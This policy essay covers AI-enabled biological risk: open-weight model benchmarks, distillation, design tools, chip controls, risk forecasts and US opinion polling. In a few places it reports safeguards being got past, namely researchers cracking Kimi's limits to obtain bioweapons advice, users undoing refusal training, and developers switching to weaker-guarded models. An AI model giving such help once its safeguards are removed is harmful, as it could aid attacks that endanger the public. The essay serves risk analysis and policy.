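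The gap briefly closed in 2024 but reopened in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). An attacker without access to a data center has to wait slightly longer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the leaders.

Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Private testing gives defenders more time to adapt if companies tell them what they find.

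### What open-weight models know about dangerous biology

Open-weight models now beat experts on written tests of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection, with 12 others. The expert scores come from people who often answered only questions in their own specialty.

| Subject of the test | Experts | Beam | Best open-weight model |
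|---|---|---|---|
| Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with pathogens that could be used as weapons | Median below 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |
| Routine molecular biology | Median below 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | Average below 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

Even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on the pathogen test. The adaptation buffer is already over for this kind of knowledge. But these written tests don't measure whether a model helps someone succeed in a laboratory.

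Reflection trained Beam to refuse dangerous requests. On the company's safety test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. A user who controls the model can try to undo this training. Other open-weight models have similar weaknesses. Researchers got biological weapons advice from Kimi after defeating its safeguards, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026).

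Developers also can't enforce their most adjustable safeguards on a model that others run. SecureBio found that after Google tightened Gemini 3.1 Pro's biology safeguards in 2026, nearly all refusals came from a classifier outside the model. Anyone running an open-weight model could leave such a classifier out. Filtering the training data is more promising because the effects are harder to reverse. Reflection filtered out personal data and sexual content but postponed filters tailored to individual harms until future models.

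Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited," partly because Beam adds no material danger compared with similar open-weight models. Meta similarly judged in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) that an open release was unlikely to add catastrophic risk, because the model did no better than comparable open ones.

This reasoning makes sense for a single release. If Reflection had withheld Beam, anyone could still have downloaded GLM-5.2, which scored 60.7% on the pathogen test. But if every developer reasons this way, the overall danger can keep rising, because each can publish a model slightly better than the last and call the difference immaterial. A fixed limit on what developers may publish would prevent this only if nearly all developers followed it.

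### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company doesn't need the stronger model's parameters, so protecting them from theft doesn't prevent distillation.

A ban on distillation itself would be impractical because developers also use it on their own models. Reflection, for example, trained one version of Beam for general ability and another for safety, then used distillation to combine them.

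Safeguards can make distillation less useful for dangerous skills, since a model that refuses to write exploits produces none for another model to learn from. But developers can turn to models with weaker safeguards, as Zhipu's staff did when Fable's safeguards got in their way.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can transfer a lot of ability even when the answers are harmless. A company that copied a model's general biological reasoning this way might also get some of the dangerous ability, since the AAV test suggests that the two overlap. Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation shortens the lag between open and closed models.

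### Small tools for designing proteins and viruses

Biological design tools are specialized models trained on biological data to help design proteins and other biological agents. They can speed up the development of vaccines and medicines, but Moulange and colleagues warn that the tools could also help someone make a pathogen more transmissible or disguise its DNA from screening software.

These tools were cheap from the start. RoseTTAFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took four weeks to train on eight chips and cost about $10,000. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report biological models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations. RoseTTAFold used at most 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup>, about 270 times less. A threshold low enough to include it would cover any laboratory that ran eight chips for a month.

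Regulators would also have trouble finding the developers, who work in universities and small companies around the world. Many publish their models so that other scientists can check and build on the work. US export rules exempt much published software and basic research, and open-source licenses usually disclaim the developer's liability for misuse.

In 2023 Moulange and colleagues expected well-funded, technically skilled groups to be the first to misuse biological design tools, because turning a design into a weapon was still hard. They also thought that chatbots might help less skilled people use these tools. Restricting general-purpose AI could therefore reduce the danger from unrestricted design tools. Moulange and colleagues favored measures that work whatever a tool costs to train, such as testing it for dangerous abilities, vetting its users, and screening DNA orders.

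### Developers in other countries and controls on chips

A national restriction also weakens when a foreign developer publishes a comparable model. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the commercial leaders on Raschka's index. If Chinese developers had published nothing, open-weight models might have lagged by about six months instead of three. This assumes Amazon would have progressed just as fast without Chinese models to learn from.

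China may eventually limit open-weight releases itself. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts think regulation may change as Chinese models approach the most advanced ones. Open-weight models have helped China's AI industry grow, so the government would have to weigh security against that growth.

The United States already tries to slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to advanced chips. Some evidence suggests that China is short of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But one data center can't represent a whole country, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from export controls.

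Smugglers also evade the controls. Trade data suggest that they moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is roughly what Anthropic spends on computing in a month, enough to help a Chinese developer but probably not to close the gap in computing power.

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders despite the chip controls. They might have caught up completely with more chips, or better engineering and distillation may have made up for the shortage. The available measurements don't show which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether the controls have widened the gap in ability at all.

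Toner thinks chip controls are better at limiting who can build the most advanced models than at keeping a fixed level of capability out of reach. They can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands that the most advanced models require. If she is right, controls could delay the first Chinese model with a dangerous ability, but they would do much less to stop small groups from matching that ability a few years later.

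### What a delay is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophic attack has a 2% chance of happening each year once a dangerous ability is widely available, and that a restriction delays the ability's spread by one year.

If defenses that eliminate the danger will be ready in two years, the restriction's one-year delay halves the total chance of a catastrophe, from about 4% to 2%. If defenses never improve, the delay lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe over 50 years only from about 64% to 63%, though the extra year of safety is still valuable.

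The first result depends on people working on defenses as quickly as they would have without the restriction. If officials relax and start a year later, the delay from the restriction achieves little. A restriction could have this effect by making the danger less visible, so developers have a good reason to publish what they learn about the abilities they withhold.

Some defenses are also slower than the spread of AI. The new US policy on DNA screening takes about 11 months to come fully into force, more than three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag. New vaccines and factories can take years. Programmers can often fix a software flaw much faster, so a six-month head start may help more in computer security than in biology, if the organizations running the software install the fixes.

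A restriction may keep some of its benefit even after an open-weight model has the same ability, because running a large open-weight model takes money and skill. Beam has about 500 billion parameters, which need roughly 250 gigabytes of memory even when compressed, far more than an ordinary gaming computer has. But an attacker can rent computers with enough memory, and a smaller model may be able to do the same job a year later.

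## Expert forecasts, public opinion and votes

Experts surveyed in 2025 thought AI could make a human-caused epidemic four or five times as likely, and that strict safeguards and DNA screening could remove most of the increase. These numbers are rough guesses but useful for judging narrow restrictions. Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules, but the AI ballot measures in November 2026 concerned data centers, not dangerous uses.

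### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The institute asked them how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how their answers would change under various assumptions about AI.

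| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strict safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk and the precautions remove 0.85 points, about nine-tenths of the increase. But the precautions were stricter than anything governments have adopted. The experts were told to assume that the most advanced models had to be proprietary, with safeguards against jailbreaks, and that major economies required DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders. In reality, many capable models are open-weight and US screening rules don't cover every buyer, so today's safeguards probably remove a smaller share of the risk.

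The experts' predictions about AI itself have been poor. Most of them expected it to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. People in a later survey, however, greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial. When Parry and colleagues told 65 of them the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The experts may have assumed that a model that did this well on the virologists' test would also be a great help in a laboratory, so the fact that AI has passed the test doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%.

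Forecasters also disagree widely. Before learning the trial's results, a quarter of Parry and colleagues' respondents put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Williams writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters generally predict lower biological risks than experts do. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses such forecasts to calculate the yearly chance, between 2030 and 2050, that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity, and gets 0.06% for superforecasters and 0.35% for experts. Superforecasters also predicted the laboratory trial better than virologists did, but the groups were too small to settle which is more reliable.

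### From test results to expected deaths

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, breaks the risk into steps that people can debate separately. He considers only individuals or very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic. The table shows his estimates for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The second column assumes that AI without added safeguards can coach them through both the laboratory work and the planning.

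| Step | Without this AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates with the means to try | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| Share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police | 26% | 26% |
| Number who would try each year, per million capable people | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Chance that an attempt starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% |

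Multiplying the rows gives a yearly chance of about 0.03% without the AI and 0.7% with it. Righetti makes similar estimates for biologists with laboratory PhDs and for everyone else. For all three groups together, the chance rises from 0.15% to about 1%, which adds roughly 12,000 expected deaths a year. One US agency values a life at $8.75 million, which puts the added harm at about $100 billion a year.

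The number of people who would try is the hardest to estimate. Past plots involving biological weapons suggest a rate of about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. If such attempts were as common as plots to assassinate US presidents, the rate would be about 0.1. Some survey answers were as high as 100, which Righetti finds unreasonable. The public record is incomplete, since the police don't announce every plot they stop. If the true rate is a tenth of Righetti's estimate, the risk is also a tenth of what he estimates. He also assumes that AI would double the rate among graduates, because people are more willing to try something likely to work.

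Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were a little lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. But they had read a draft containing his numbers, which may have influenced theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey doesn't independently confirm the model either, because Righetti used some of the survey's data.

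Even such uncertain numbers can help when most of the range supports the same decision. Righetti's range for the added harm is $10 billion to $1 trillion a year. Suppose that people send AI models 10 million dangerous biology requests a year, an invented number, and that blocking them all would prevent all of the added harm. Each blocked request would then prevent $10,000 of harm on his central estimate and $1,000 at the low end. Both exceed the $526 needed to justify the classifier in the earlier example, which had a 5% false-positive rate and cost users $1 per harmless request blocked. If each false positive cost users $1,000 instead, each dangerous request blocked would have to prevent $526,000 of harm, which is more than the $100,000 at the top of Righetti's range. Better estimates of what false positives cost would therefore be at least as useful as better forecasts of attacks.

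If AI will earn trillions of dollars a year, as Amodei expects, then preventing $100 billion of harm doesn't justify a development limit that would give up a large part of that value. But Righetti's $100 billion estimate leaves out governments, larger groups, other weapons and anything AI might do on its own. He estimates that the added harm would be about $440 billion if AI could also help discover new viruses. In both scenarios he favors targeted safeguards, which he compares to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

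All these figures depend on AI becoming good enough to enable another 10% of science graduates to make a virus. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no effect close to that size, though newer models may help more.

### What Americans say they want

In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling center, asked 2,140 US adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

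Poll results on AI depend partly on which answers people can choose. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup (2026) found that 39% think AI does more harm than good, but it also offered the answer that the harm and good are equal, which 52% chose. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys to see whether wording explained the negative results. The wording changed the percentages, but more people were negative than positive in every survey. In one of them, by Pew, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer.

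Support for strong restrictions depends even more on wording. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, only 30% chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated," while 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who support a pause when asked about it alone evidently prefer something milder when they can choose it.

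Some pollsters also mention a drawback. When Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," 86% were in favor. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. But the many people who think AI is moving too fast would hardly see slower development as a drawback. A harder question would be whether they would accept a worse chatbot, a higher price or a two-year delay to a new drug.

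None of these questions is about blocking particular dangerous uses. Quinnipiac came closest when it asked people what concerned them more. 52% said people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said AI agents doing so on their own. This suggests that rules against misuse would be popular, but it doesn't show how many harmless biology questions people would let a company block.

Advocacy groups have tested more specific proposals. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered, and overriding state AI laws was the least popular option. The institute campaigns for AI safety and chose which alternatives to offer, so its result is weaker evidence than Quinnipiac's, though the two are consistent.

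Many Americans want rules but distrust the people who would write them. In a Fox News poll from early 2026, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust may make the public more willing to support independent testing than government licenses or company promises.

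AI is not yet a fully partisan issue. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Donald Trump. But a partisan gap may be opening. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans consider AI's risks very serious. If AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans may start to oppose restrictions they now accept.

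### Opinion in other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about it than negative (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Frequent use doesn't seem to ease people's worries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future.

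Governments elsewhere may therefore feel less pressure from voters to slow AI down, which would make it harder to agree on a development limit. The survey is much weaker evidence about support for a ban on AI helping people make pathogens, because someone who is excited about AI tutors and cheaper medicine has no reason to want terrorists to use the same models.

### The votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll, 65% of respondents opposed building data centers in their communities, according to *55% of Americans Say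 AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*.

These votes show that people will turn down AI investment when they expect it to harm them personally. Opponents of the data centers cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. In a poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 24% named blackouts, compared with 21% for job losses.

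But voting against a data center is different from voting to restrict dangerous uses of AI. A town that rejects a data center keeps the water the center would have used and can go on using chatbots, while the developer looks for another site. If enough towns refuse, computing will become scarcer and AI may develop more slowly, somewhat as it would under a development limit. Attackers could still use existing models.

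The success of campaigns against data centers is weak evidence that voters would fight as hard for a safety classifier. People who live near a data center know that it will affect them and can organize against it. Nobody knows in advance who would die in an engineered epidemic, so the potential victims don't form a similar group.

### Campaign groups and lobbyists

AI companies and safety advocates both tried to influence the congressional elections. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety ones did well, but AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and a candidate backed by a safety group may have won for reasons unrelated to AI.

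Lobbying has so far done more to weaken rules than to prevent them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Large technology companies also sought to have Congress stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove such a measure from a budget bill.

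According to Transformer, the election made strong federal legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Ortutay and Sanders report that he has resisted slowing AI development because he worries that doing so would give China an advantage. A narrow rule against misuse would do little to slow American companies, so he would have less reason to veto it.

Such a rule may still have to wait, because Congress may start with the issues candidates raised in 2026. They talked about job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). By the election, Congress had not required every supplier to screen DNA orders, although the idea has supporters in both parties and among AI companies. Hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of DNA screening, so legislators lose few votes by delaying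 it.
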